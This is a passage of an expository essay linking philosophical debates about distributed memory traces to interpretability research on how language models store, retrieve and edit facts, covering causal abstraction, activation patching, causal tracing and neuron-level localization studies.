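Langland-Hassan explains why telling memories apart by the events that caused them seems to require a separate trace for each event. Suppose Lucy had similar parties for her sixth and eighth birthdays. If each party left its own trace, the trace she uses determines which party she is remembering, even if she thinks it is the other one. If both parties helped produce a single trace, her use of that trace doesn't determine which party she is remembering.

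### Robins's argument

Around 2010, Sven Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian defended versions of the causal theory in which memory traces are distributed over a network. For their account of such traces they relied on Sutton (1998), in *Philosophy and memory traces*, who holds that memories are blended and that people reconstruct them at recall. Robins argues that distributed traces and the causal theory are incompatible:

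1. According to the causal theory, the origin of a trace is what distinguishes remembering an event from relearning about it.
2. So each remembered event needs a trace whose history leads back to that event in particular.
3. Distributed traces of similar events overlap, and each new experience changes connections that earlier ones had also changed.
4. As a result, a single experience leaves no lasting mark of its own by which anyone could detect its influence on a later memory.
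5. So if memory traces are distributed, the causal theory is false.

Lucy's parties illustrate the third and fourth steps. Suppose her memory has a weight from "party" to "cake" that starts at 0. After each party, the delta rule moves it halfway towards 1 if there was cake and halfway towards 0 if there wasn't. Cake at the sixth birthday raises the weight to 0.5, and cake at the eighth raises it to 0.75. If the thought of a party now brings cake to mind, it does so through the weight of 0.75, and we can't tell from that number how much each party contributed.

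The same weight could result from relearning. Suppose Lucy forgot the sixth birthday completely, so the weight fell back to 0, and her mother's description then raised it to 0.5. After the eighth birthday, the weight would still be 0.75.

Robins considers the reply that a trace is a disposition to form a representation, much as Block and Jackson suggested for beliefs. She says that if this means only that the person can still represent the event, the theory no longer needs distributed traces. If the disposition consists of connection strengths, later events will alter those too.

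### Is it enough to have made a difference?

Robins often puts her point in terms of what anyone could detect, but the causal theory is about what caused a memory, whether or not anyone can find out. Nobody could work out Lucy's history from a weight of 0.75 alone, but someone who had recorded every change to it could still say that the sixth birthday added 0.5 and the eighth added 0.25.

It would be too weak for the causal theory to require only that the event made some difference to the weights that produced the memory. Each later party halves the difference that Lucy's sixth birthday made, so after ten later parties it is about 0.0005, but it never reaches zero. If any difference were enough, Lucy would count as remembering her sixth birthday whenever she pictured it accurately, however little of the picture came from that day. Kent would count as remembering his accident if the amnesia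 had spared a tiny part of the original trace, even though nearly everything he now believes about the accident came from Gray.

It is also unclear how to measure the difference an event makes to a weight. The sixth birthday added 0.5 at the time. Without it, the eighth would have raised the weight from 0 to 0.5, only 0.25 below its actual final value of 0.75. The two measurements would agree in a memory that simply adds its traces together. They disagree here because the delta rule changes a weight less when the memory already predicts the event.

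A better requirement might be that details of the memory depend on details of the event. Suppose only the eighth birthday had a magician. Only that party raised the weight from "party" to "magician", and if a clown had come instead, Lucy might now recall a clown. Her memory of the magician therefore depends on that party in particular, whereas her memory of cake may not depend on either one in particular. McClelland and Rumelhart described their model similarly in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that the traces "are not kept separate", but that features of particular experiences tend to survive until other traces cancel them.

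This makes Robins's fourth step a matter of degree. She accepts that such a memory can recover a recent party accurately, but thinks the party's distinctive influence soon fades. Her argument is strongest for similar events that happened long ago, and weaker for unusual ones that later experience has barely overwritten.

### Langland-Hassan's reply

Langland-Hassan accepts that several events can shape one trace. To keep the causal theory, he proposes that something other than the trace connects a memory to a single event. He compares traces to stage props that a theatre company uses in many scenes. The props for Lucy's living room may come from years of seeing it, and she can use them to picture any party held there.

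His main evidence is what he calls forgetting through repetition. He has made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He first made steel-cut oatmeal only three months ago, but he has made it about once a week since and can't remember the first time, although he is confident he could picture it accurately. He suggests that cooking saag paneer left him believing he had made it only once, and that he lost the corresponding belief about oatmeal when he made it again.

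On this proposal, a person remembers an event if observing it produced such a belief, and if that belief and suitable props have lasted and now help produce the representation. The props may be older than the event. Relearning about the event doesn't count as remembering it, because the belief then comes from someone else's testimony.

Langland-Hassan offers a different connection for recent events of a kind that a person has experienced many times. For example, Jonah locks his apartment, walks down the hallway and wonders whether he locked the door. Because he has just seen himself do it, he can picture it unusually easily, and this ease makes it feel familiar. The effect soon wears off, so it couldn't help Lucy remember a childhood birthday.

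The belief that something happened only once also has to be stored. Langland-Hassan assumes that there is a fact about whether someone has kept a particular belief since the event. If beliefs are stored in shared weights, Ramsey, Stich and Garon would question that assumption, and Robins could ask how anyone connects the belief to the event. Langland-Hassan's proposal therefore faces the same problem with beliefs as with traces, unless beliefs are separate in a way that traces are not.

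Forgetting through repetition is also weaker evidence against separate traces than Langland-Hassan suggests. He argues that a brain would gain nothing by storing fifteen traces it couldn't tell apart, since one would do as well. But Hintzman's memory model, which stores examples as separate traces, reconstructed a category better the more examples it held. Someone with this kind of memory could likewise get better at picturing oatmeal-making in general while finding it harder to pick out the first time they made it.

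Michaelian has since abandoned the causal requirement. Langland-Hassan reports that Michaelian now thinks remembering is imagining an episode from one's own past using a reliable system. Michaelian sees no compelling reason to deny that relearning can count as remembering.

### Sutton on blended memories

Sutton is more willing to accept that memories blend. He argues that the causal connections between an event and a later memory are multiple and indirect, and depend on the circumstances of recall. He still thinks that memory needs traces, because otherwise an event would have to affect recall years later with nothing connecting the two. But he doesn't think a trace has to keep the same form or belong to one event. He regards interference and distortion as normal features of human memory that a theory should explain.

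In *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, Sutton and O'Brien (2023) argue that traces can be distributed and have content while still fitting a causal theory that treats remembering as partly constructive. Sutton and another co-author point to a remaining difficulty for Martin and Deutscher, who require a memory to be accurate within certain limits. If remembering is constructive, there may be no clear way to set those limits.

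On Sutton's view, past events still cause memories, but this doesn't settle which event a blended memory is of. If Lucy's picture of a party draws on both birthdays, both helped cause it. Her intention to recall the sixth might make it a memory of that one, but then her intention distinguishes the two memories, rather than their causal histories.

### Mace on the boundaries of a trace

Following a trace from an event to its recall also requires recognizing it as the same trace at both times. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025), Mace argues that neuroscientists have no principled way to do this. For example, they can identify a group of cells involved in a memory by genetically modifying animals so that active neurons produce a green fluorescent protein. But it is unclear whether finding the same trace again means finding the same cells, the same connections between them, or the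 same connections to other areas.

Mace's *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* (2026) develops the point for engrams, the lasting changes that learning makes in the brain and that recall uses. If researchers add neurons to a group they have proposed as an engram, they may have a better estimate of the engram's boundary or a different candidate. It is also unclear whether the vehicle is a set of molecules, synapses or neurons, because experiments that alter one usually alter others too. Coarse descriptions, such as the percentage of neurons active in a region, are often enough for researchers' purposes, but two memories could match on that measure without sharing any neurons.

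Mace presents these problems as gaps in what researchers know, so they don't show that engrams have no boundaries. She recommends a pragmatic attitude to claims about vehicles. Najenson (2025) is more optimistic, and proposes in *Engrams and causal specificity* that we distinguish engrams by how specifically they affect memories and behaviour. One measure is how much activating or silencing particular cells reduces uncertainty about which memory an animal will retrieve. Robins argues in *Stable Engrams and Neural Dynamics* that the brain's constant activity is no reason to reject engram theory. Her earlier argument was about what would follow if traces were distributed, and left open whether they are.

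Some of these difficulties don't arise for artificial networks, because researchers can read every weight exactly and record each change during training. But the problem of Lucy's parties remains, since even a complete record doesn't determine how much of a weight's value to attribute to each of the events that changed it.

### Same origin or same content

A child may learn that dogs have fur from a hundred dogs and several picture books. She has then stored one item if we count by content, but more than a hundred if we count by origin. She can also learn two unrelated facts at a single party, perhaps that her aunt lives in Leeds and that candle wax is hot. These have different contents but the same origin.

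Contents therefore need not become harder to tell apart when a network loses track of their origins. A network may keep no record of which dog it learned about fur from, but still store "Dogs have fur" separately from "Cats have paws". Robins's argument threatens the causal theory's account of remembering particular events, but it doesn't show that a network can't store facts separately.

A record of training can nevertheless help divide a network's weights into components. Many different sums can give the same weights, but only one consists of the changes that training actually made. If Network A had learned from one statement at a time, its final weights would be its starting weights plus all those changes. Training repeats each statement many times, so we would first have to sort the training events by content. Adding up the changes for each statement would then give sixteen terms.

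These terms need not have separate roles. The sixth birthday added 0.5 to a weight that ended at 0.75, so subtracting its contribution leaves 0.25. If Lucy had missed that party, the weight would have been 0.5, so removing what an event added is not the same as producing the memory that would have existed without it.

Two networks with the same weights give the same answers, even if their training differed. Dividing stored contents by the events that caused them can therefore show how a network acquired its weights, but it can't by itself show which stored content an answer depends on.

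## Telling contents apart by intervention and causal abstraction

Finding out which stored content an answer depends on requires changing something in the network and seeing whether the answer changes. This suggests another criterion, by which two contents are distinct in a network if some change to the network alters behaviour that depends on one but not behaviour that depends on the other. In an example that Ramsey, Stich and Garon discuss, an expert applies this kind of test by erasing one sentence from a word processor's memory.

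### Clean interventions

Suppose y always equals 2x and z always equals 3x. Someone who only observes these values can't tell whether z depends on x alone or is the sum of x and y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a similar pair of equations to show that an intervention can distinguish the two cases. If someone sets y to a new value while x stays the same, z changes only if it depends on y. The same question arises for activations, because a unit may switch on whenever a sentence is about dogs even though no later unit depends on it.

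An intervention also has to be "surgical", which means that any effect must come through the thing the experimenter set out to change. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because taking it has a placebo effect, so recovery can follow the intervention even though the drug didn't cause it.

The philosopher James Woodward adds that a good intervention is specific. Pounding an almond into paste is a poor way to study the effects of its colour, because the pounding changes so much else. Woodward distinguishes this specificity from fine-grained control, in which many settings of a cause produce many different settings of its effect. A radio's tuning dial gives fine-grained control over what it plays, while its power switch doesn't. Disabling a whole layer of a language model might stop it answering that dogs have fur, but, like pounding the almond, it would change much else. A change that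 removed only that answer would be specific, but we would learn more from one that could replace "fur" with "scales" or "feathers".

### Harding's conditions for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding applies these ideas to language models. She proposes three conditions for a model's activations to represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

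A researcher tests for information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checking its predictions on new inputs. The researcher tests for use by changing the activations so that they carry less information about the property, and seeing whether the model's performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the change makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using information about number. If the model switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, the result is not evidence that it was using that information, even if "was" is a worse answer.

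Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT might have represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this by changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

Harding recognizes that distinct contents can share a vehicle. The same activations may carry information about whether each noun is singular or plural and about the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, so an intervention on one kind of information may damage the other. She therefore requires that an intervention leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

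A change to the activations at right angles to the direction that another probe reads leaves that probe's reading the same, as with the keys of a linear associator. If there are more properties than units, usually no change leaves all the other readings exactly the same. Where two properties can't be separated, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

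Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition for information and a related one for use, but rejects the one for misrepresentation on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Unlike Harding, it also avoids making representation relative to a task. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways to allow for error. One is to assume a task, and the other is to count only information in a usable format, such as what a linear decoder can extract. Even the best linear decoder may make mistakes, and these could count as misrepresentations. This dispute has little bearing on whether two contents are distinct, which depends mainly on whether the model uses each of them and whether a researcher can change one without changing the other.

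### Causal abstraction

Harding's tests take one property at a time. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how several contents work together. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a network with a much simpler causal model, which has a few named variables and a rule for computing each one. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the model, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The two match exactly if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

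τ(state of the network after I) = state of the model after ω(I).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the model.

Earlier versions of the theory required each variable in the model to have its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues extended it because networks usually spread concepts over overlapping sets of units. A researcher can now convert the activations to new coordinates, for instance by rotating them, and assign each variable to some of those coordinates. Variables that share units can then still have separate roles in the network.

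The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies some of the resulting activations into a run on another input, the base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

### Swapping one fact out of two

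Suppose a small network classifies whether Inspector Clouseau's butler is lying. One input, h, is 1 if the hotel is closed, and the other, t, is 1 if the morning train is out of service. The network has two hidden units, a = h + t and b = h − t. Its output unit computes 3a + b and switches on, indicating "lying", if the total exceeds 1.5. The total equals 4h + 2t, so either fact alone is enough to switch the unit on. The causal model has three variables, HOTEL, TRAIN and LYING, and LYING is "yes" if HOTEL or TRAIN is "yes".

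Suppose both facts hold in the base input, so a is 2 and b is 0, and neither holds in the source, so both units are 0. If we change HOTEL to its value in the source, the model predicts that the butler is still lying, because the train is still out of service.

One hypothesis is that unit a carries HOTEL and unit b carries TRAIN. Copying a from the source makes both units 0, and the output switches off. Under the model it should have stayed on, so this swap fails. Over all 32 combinations of a base, a source and a variable to swap, the network gives the predicted answer in 24, or 75 per cent. This is no better than leaving the network alone, which would also score 75 per cent because many swaps shouldn't change the answer.

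A better hypothesis is that HOTEL is (a + b)/2 and TRAIN is (a − b)/2. Copying only (a + b)/2 from the source sets that value to 0 and leaves (a − b)/2 at 1, so a becomes 1 and b becomes −1. The total is 2 and the output stays on, as predicted. Translating this new state gives HOTEL "no", TRAIN "yes" and LYING "yes". Translating the original state and then setting HOTEL to "no" gives the same result. All 32 swaps succeed, so each fact can change without the other even though they share both hidden units.

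When both facts hold, swapping either one leaves the answer the same, so the answer alone can't show which fact the network relied on. The total shows that both contributed, because it drops from 6 to 2 without the fact about the hotel and from 6 to 4 without the fact about the train. An idle fact would not have changed the total. Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted that a network with shared storage could allow this distinction between a belief at work and an idle one. The distinction makes good sense in this network, although the two facts arrive as inputs and the weights don't store them.

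Geiger and colleagues give a larger example, in which a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The causal model checks each pair separately and then compares the results. A network they built by hand to work this way agreed with the model on every swap. They also describe a network trained on the task. Its weights did not show how it worked, but earlier research had used a computer to learn a rotation of its activations under which the network matched the same causal model.

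Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide the contents. Geiger and colleagues mention a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson target, but naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, since it would peck at scarlet too. Similarly, if swapping "dog" for "wolf" never affects what a network does with a stored fact about fur, the fact may be about a broader class of animals than dogs.

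Harding points out a weakness in copying activations from another input. Researchers who use this method must assume that the network represents the other input correctly and that the two inputs differ only in the property of interest. We know this is true of the butler network because we built it, but researchers studying a language model are often trying to find out whether it represents its inputs correctly.

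### Matching any network to any algorithm

The butler network matched its causal model only after we translated its activations into new coordinates. That translation was simple, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible translation, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

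- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer responds to each input with a different activation pattern.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation pattern that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the translation can work like a codebook. Each input produces its own activation pattern, so the codebook can pair each pattern with the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, these values may form a combination that no single input produces. The codebook can assign this combination to any activation pattern that leads to the algorithm's predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The network then gives the predicted answer, but only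 because the algorithm's computation is built into the codebook.

A proof that such a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained translations of varying complexity. Their first task was similar to the one with pairs of shapes. With linear translations, two of the three algorithms matched the network much less closely at its third layer than at earlier ones. With flexible nonlinear translations, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex translations reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights.

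The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For example, after a passage in which Kristi and Juana find a mango, the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear translations, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It could also be matched, less accurately, to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. A close match therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

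### Restricting the translation

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as the rotation in the butler example. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most flexible translations scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear translations. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may partly learn the task themselves. Growing evidence also suggests that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear test could miss. But allowing nonlinear translations risks finding contents that aren't there, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

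The restriction could instead come from the network. Harding counts a probe only if it is a plausible stand-in for how later layers extract the information, and she treats linearity as a reasonable default that evidence could overturn. *Use and usability* points out that information in one brain area is not usable by another if it can't get there in time or in a suitable form. On this approach, a complicated translation is acceptable only if there is reason to think later layers do something comparable. This seems right in principle, but it requires knowing something about how the later layers work, which is often what the researcher is trying to discover.

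Another safeguard is to test the translation on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. However, their translations did generalize to new examples that were more like the training ones. New inputs are therefore a useful check only if they differ enough from the training inputs.

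### Interventions through inactive pathways

A linear translation can still mislead if the swap affects the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose three hidden units receive information about the hotel. Unit p is 1 when the hotel is closed, but has no influence on the output. Unit q feeds the output with a weight of 2, but is 0 for every input. Unit r is also 1 when the hotel is closed, and feeds the output with a weight of 1. The output switches on if the total exceeds 0.5, so the network's answer normally depends on r alone.

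We now swap only the part of the activations along the direction halfway between p and q. If the hotel is closed in the base and open in the source, p drops from 1 to 0.5 and q from 0 to −0.5. The total becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the output switches off, as if the network had represented the hotel as open. The reverse swap raises q to 0.5 and switches the output on. Every swap succeeds without changing r, so the intervention, like the placebo, produces the expected result through the wrong mechanism.

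*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such a result an interpretability illusion. The illusion can also arise when researchers swap several directions at once, and the paper demonstrates it on the task with two names. Wu, Geiger and others replied that some sensible explanations would count as illusions by the same standard.

The butler network shows why the two are hard to separate. One possible test for an illusion is to leave out the part of a direction that later units ignore and swap only the rest. This works for p and q because, without p, the swap would copy only q, which is always 0, and would change nothing. But in the butler network, the hidden activations affect the output only through the total, 3a + b, which mixes the two facts. Swapping the total alone would change both facts at once, so the test would reject HOTEL too.

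A more useful test is whether the swap produces activations that could occur normally. Changing HOTEL left the butler network with a = 1 and b = −1, the same pattern it has when only the train is out of service. No input could produce a q of −0.5. In a large language model, few swaps will reproduce a normal pattern exactly, so researchers have to judge how unusual a pattern can be before they stop trusting the result.

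### Four requirements for a test on weights

These methods usually change activations, so they can show that a network uses two contents separately while it processes an input, but not how the weights store them. A comparable test on weights would make a lasting change and then examine the network's answers to many inputs. To count as changing one stored content, the change should meet four requirements:

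1. It is specific. The content changes in the intended way, for instance from "Dogs have fur" to "Dogs have scales", and the answer doesn't just get worse.
2. It has no effect on unrelated contents. The network still answers that cats have paws and that Paris is in France.
3. It affects everything that follows from the content. If dogs now have scales, the network should also change its answer about whether they shed hair.
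4. It succeeds under rewording. The network gives the new answer to "What covers a dog's body?" as well as to the sentence that the researcher used to make the change.

The first two requirements carry over from Harding's conditions on activations. They are too weak alone, because small changes to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A could probably meet them for any of its answers, and so could changes to an untrained network. The other two help distinguish changing a content from changing a response. If an editor only blocks the word "fur" after "Dogs have", the network will still answer a reworded question as before. Network A can't be tested with rewordings, because each statement has only one code.

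The second and third requirements can conflict unless the researcher decides beforehand which contents are related. For example, it isn't obvious whether a network that now answers that dogs have scales should also answer that wolves do. Failure to meet the third requirement can also be interpreted in more than one way. A network may have learned that dogs shed hair from its training text, without inferring it from the fact that they have fur. If changing its answer about fur doesn't change its answer about shedding, the network may have stored the two separately, which would be a reason to think its contents are more separate than expected.

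The codebook problem can also arise here. Someone who adjusts enough weights to fit a long list of answers could meet all four requirements for everything on the list, even if the network had not stored the contents separately. The test should therefore use questions, consequences and rewordings that were not used to calculate the change, much as Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on new names.

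## Where language models hold and retrieve facts

Changing one fact in a language model's weights requires deciding which weights to change. Since about 2020, researchers have approached this through localization, which means finding the layers, units or weights on which a given behaviour depends. Early results suggested that a model stores each fact in a small, identifiable place. Later results complicated this account, partly because the place where a model stores a fact need not be where it retrieves the fact or where an edit works best.

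### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each hidden unit of a transformer's MLP as one memory. The weights leading into the unit are its key, and the weights leading out are its value:

activation of unit i = f(input · keyᵢ)

layer output = activation₁ × value₁ + activation₂ × value₂ + …

Here f is the activation function. When an input resembles a unit's key, the unit activates and adds its value to the residual stream.

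To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues picked 160 of the 65,536 hidden units in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that activated each unit most and found at least one pattern for every unit, with an average of 3.6. One unit responded to text about television shows. Another responded to text ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or news coverage. For up to 3.5 per cent of units in the upper layers, the word that the unit's value favoured matched the next word of the text that activated the unit most. The rate expected by chance was 0.0004 per cent.

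These memories are not individual facts, however. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 units, so the layer's output blended hundreds of values. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single unit.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up its influence on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this with other wordings of the same fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, because a neuron that mattered for only one wording might respond to grammar or to a particular word rather than to the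 fact.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average. Facts with different relations shared almost none.

The number of neurons per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. Some neurons must also serve more than one fact. BERT's MLPs have 36,864 hidden units, and the researchers' data contained 27,738 facts. At 4.13 neurons per fact, each unit would serve about three facts if the facts were spread evenly.

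### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. It compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researcher records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
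3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets the activations at one token and layer to their clean values. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much those activations contribute.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half the loss.

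Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. The researchers then restored states while keeping the later MLPs at that token as they were in the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, but restoring higher ones worked about as well as before, which suggests that much of the lower layers' effect on the answer passes through the MLPs in between.

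"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Geva and Meng both place facts in the MLPs, but their accounts would make stored items separate in different senses. In Geva's account, each memory has its own hidden unit, so memories have separate parts. Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second weight matrix as a linear associator, in which the key is the whole pattern on the hidden units and the value is the layer's output. In their account, a fact is at most a separate component of that matrix.

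Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers rather than the middle ones. But they examined the blank, where the model predicts the answer, while Meng's main result concerns the subject, so the two methods may have found different stages of recall. Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to individual hidden units, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes mainstream editing methods as changing the second weight matrix of early MLPs.

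### Tracing and editing give different answers

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they then used Meng's method to replace the correct answer with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time.

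The correlation between the strength of tracing effects and the success of edits was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if tracing finds where a fact is stored and edits work best there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

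One reason is that the average success score for edits was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these cases, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, yet it never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent.

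Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer could then override information the model has gathered in others. They don't dismiss tracing, but they conclude that it addresses a different question, which is which activations carry information during recall. Changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

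Tracing and editing agree better when results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two ordinary language models with two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In both kinds of model, the two methods pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Tracing can therefore find the region where recall generally happens, even if it can't identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

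Tracing can also mislead when researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, as they usually do. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. Restoring ten layers at a time produced an early peak and a late one, but the late peak was the sum of many small effects. In the early layers, no single MLP recovered more than about 3 per cent of the lost probability. Eight such effects would total at most about 24 per cent, yet restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 78 per cent. These layers evidently work in combination, so testing them one by one greatly understates their effect.

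### Neurons for people and places

Neuroscientists have long debated whether a brain might have a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds to one particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for something similar in seven language models in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. For each subject, they picked the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name, compared with its usual activation on 399 unrelated prompts.

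The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99 per cent of the chosen neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score on facts about Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The search mostly found the same neuron for misspellings of Obama's name, and it found a single neuron for "Paris" written in several scripts. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the subject, not just a particular string of letters.

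Yona and colleagues also tried to supply a subject without naming it. They asked questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average activation pattern of all the subjects, and then switched on a chosen neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, and counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens. Switching on the subject's own neuron succeeded on 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent for a different subject's neuron. The 63.3 per cent may be too high, because they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each subject.

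The suppression test also does more than silence the neuron. Multiplying its activation by −3 makes it push the residual stream in the opposite direction. The resulting loss of recall shows that the neuron can block facts about Obama, but not that the model normally needs it to retrieve them.

Other models gave weaker results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 neurons passed the suppression test, but only 5 of those also worked when switched on. In OLMo-7B, the numbers were 37 and 23. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some subjects shared a neuron. Japan shared one with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid shared one with the football club Atlético de Madrid.

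### Several sets of layers for one fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs to work out a single fact. They tested 2,000 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 on Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

They first looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the activations at Merkel's name and still get "German". On average this was around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. They then tried to skip earlier layers by using activations there from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need Merkel's activations in those layers.

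The remaining layers formed a path from the name's embedding to an activation pattern that gave the right answer. Paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the Llama paths and 79 per cent of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end so early. For 80.1 per cent of the Llama prompts and 82.7 per cent of the Qwen prompts, they found a different path that also worked. These alternatives were longer and went deeper into the model. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the first steps of one path to the last steps of the other.

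Hochman and colleagues tried only some of the possible paths, so there may be more. But their search shows what a model can do under intervention, and they acknowledge that the alternative paths may play no part in normal recall. The depth of these paths also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received earlier activations for Merkel instead of those for Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended around layer 18 on average, up from layer 14.

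### Do these findings conflict?

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that identify a subject, while Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers that produce one fact about it. Both could be right. Yona and colleagues interpret their neurons as access points to facts that are spread out, much as a library might have a single catalogue card for Barack Obama but keep the books about him in many rooms. Destroying the card would make the books hard to find without removing any of them.

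It is less clear that this explanation fits any one model. The best evidence for the neurons comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues didn't test, and the neurons worked less well in the two models they did test. To check whether the activations along each path contained the subject's identity, Hochman and colleagues also copied them into another prompt and tested whether the model could write out the subject's name. It could for only 12.9 per cent of the main paths in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. These rates should be higher if retrieving a fact always begins with identifying the subject, though the test may miss an identity that the model encodes in another form.

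Combining the two methods could show whether a path for a fact about Obama can skip the layer containing the Obama neuron and still give the right answer. If it can, that neuron would be only one of several ways to reach the fact. Neither team reports such a test.

### Where a fact is stored, read and changed

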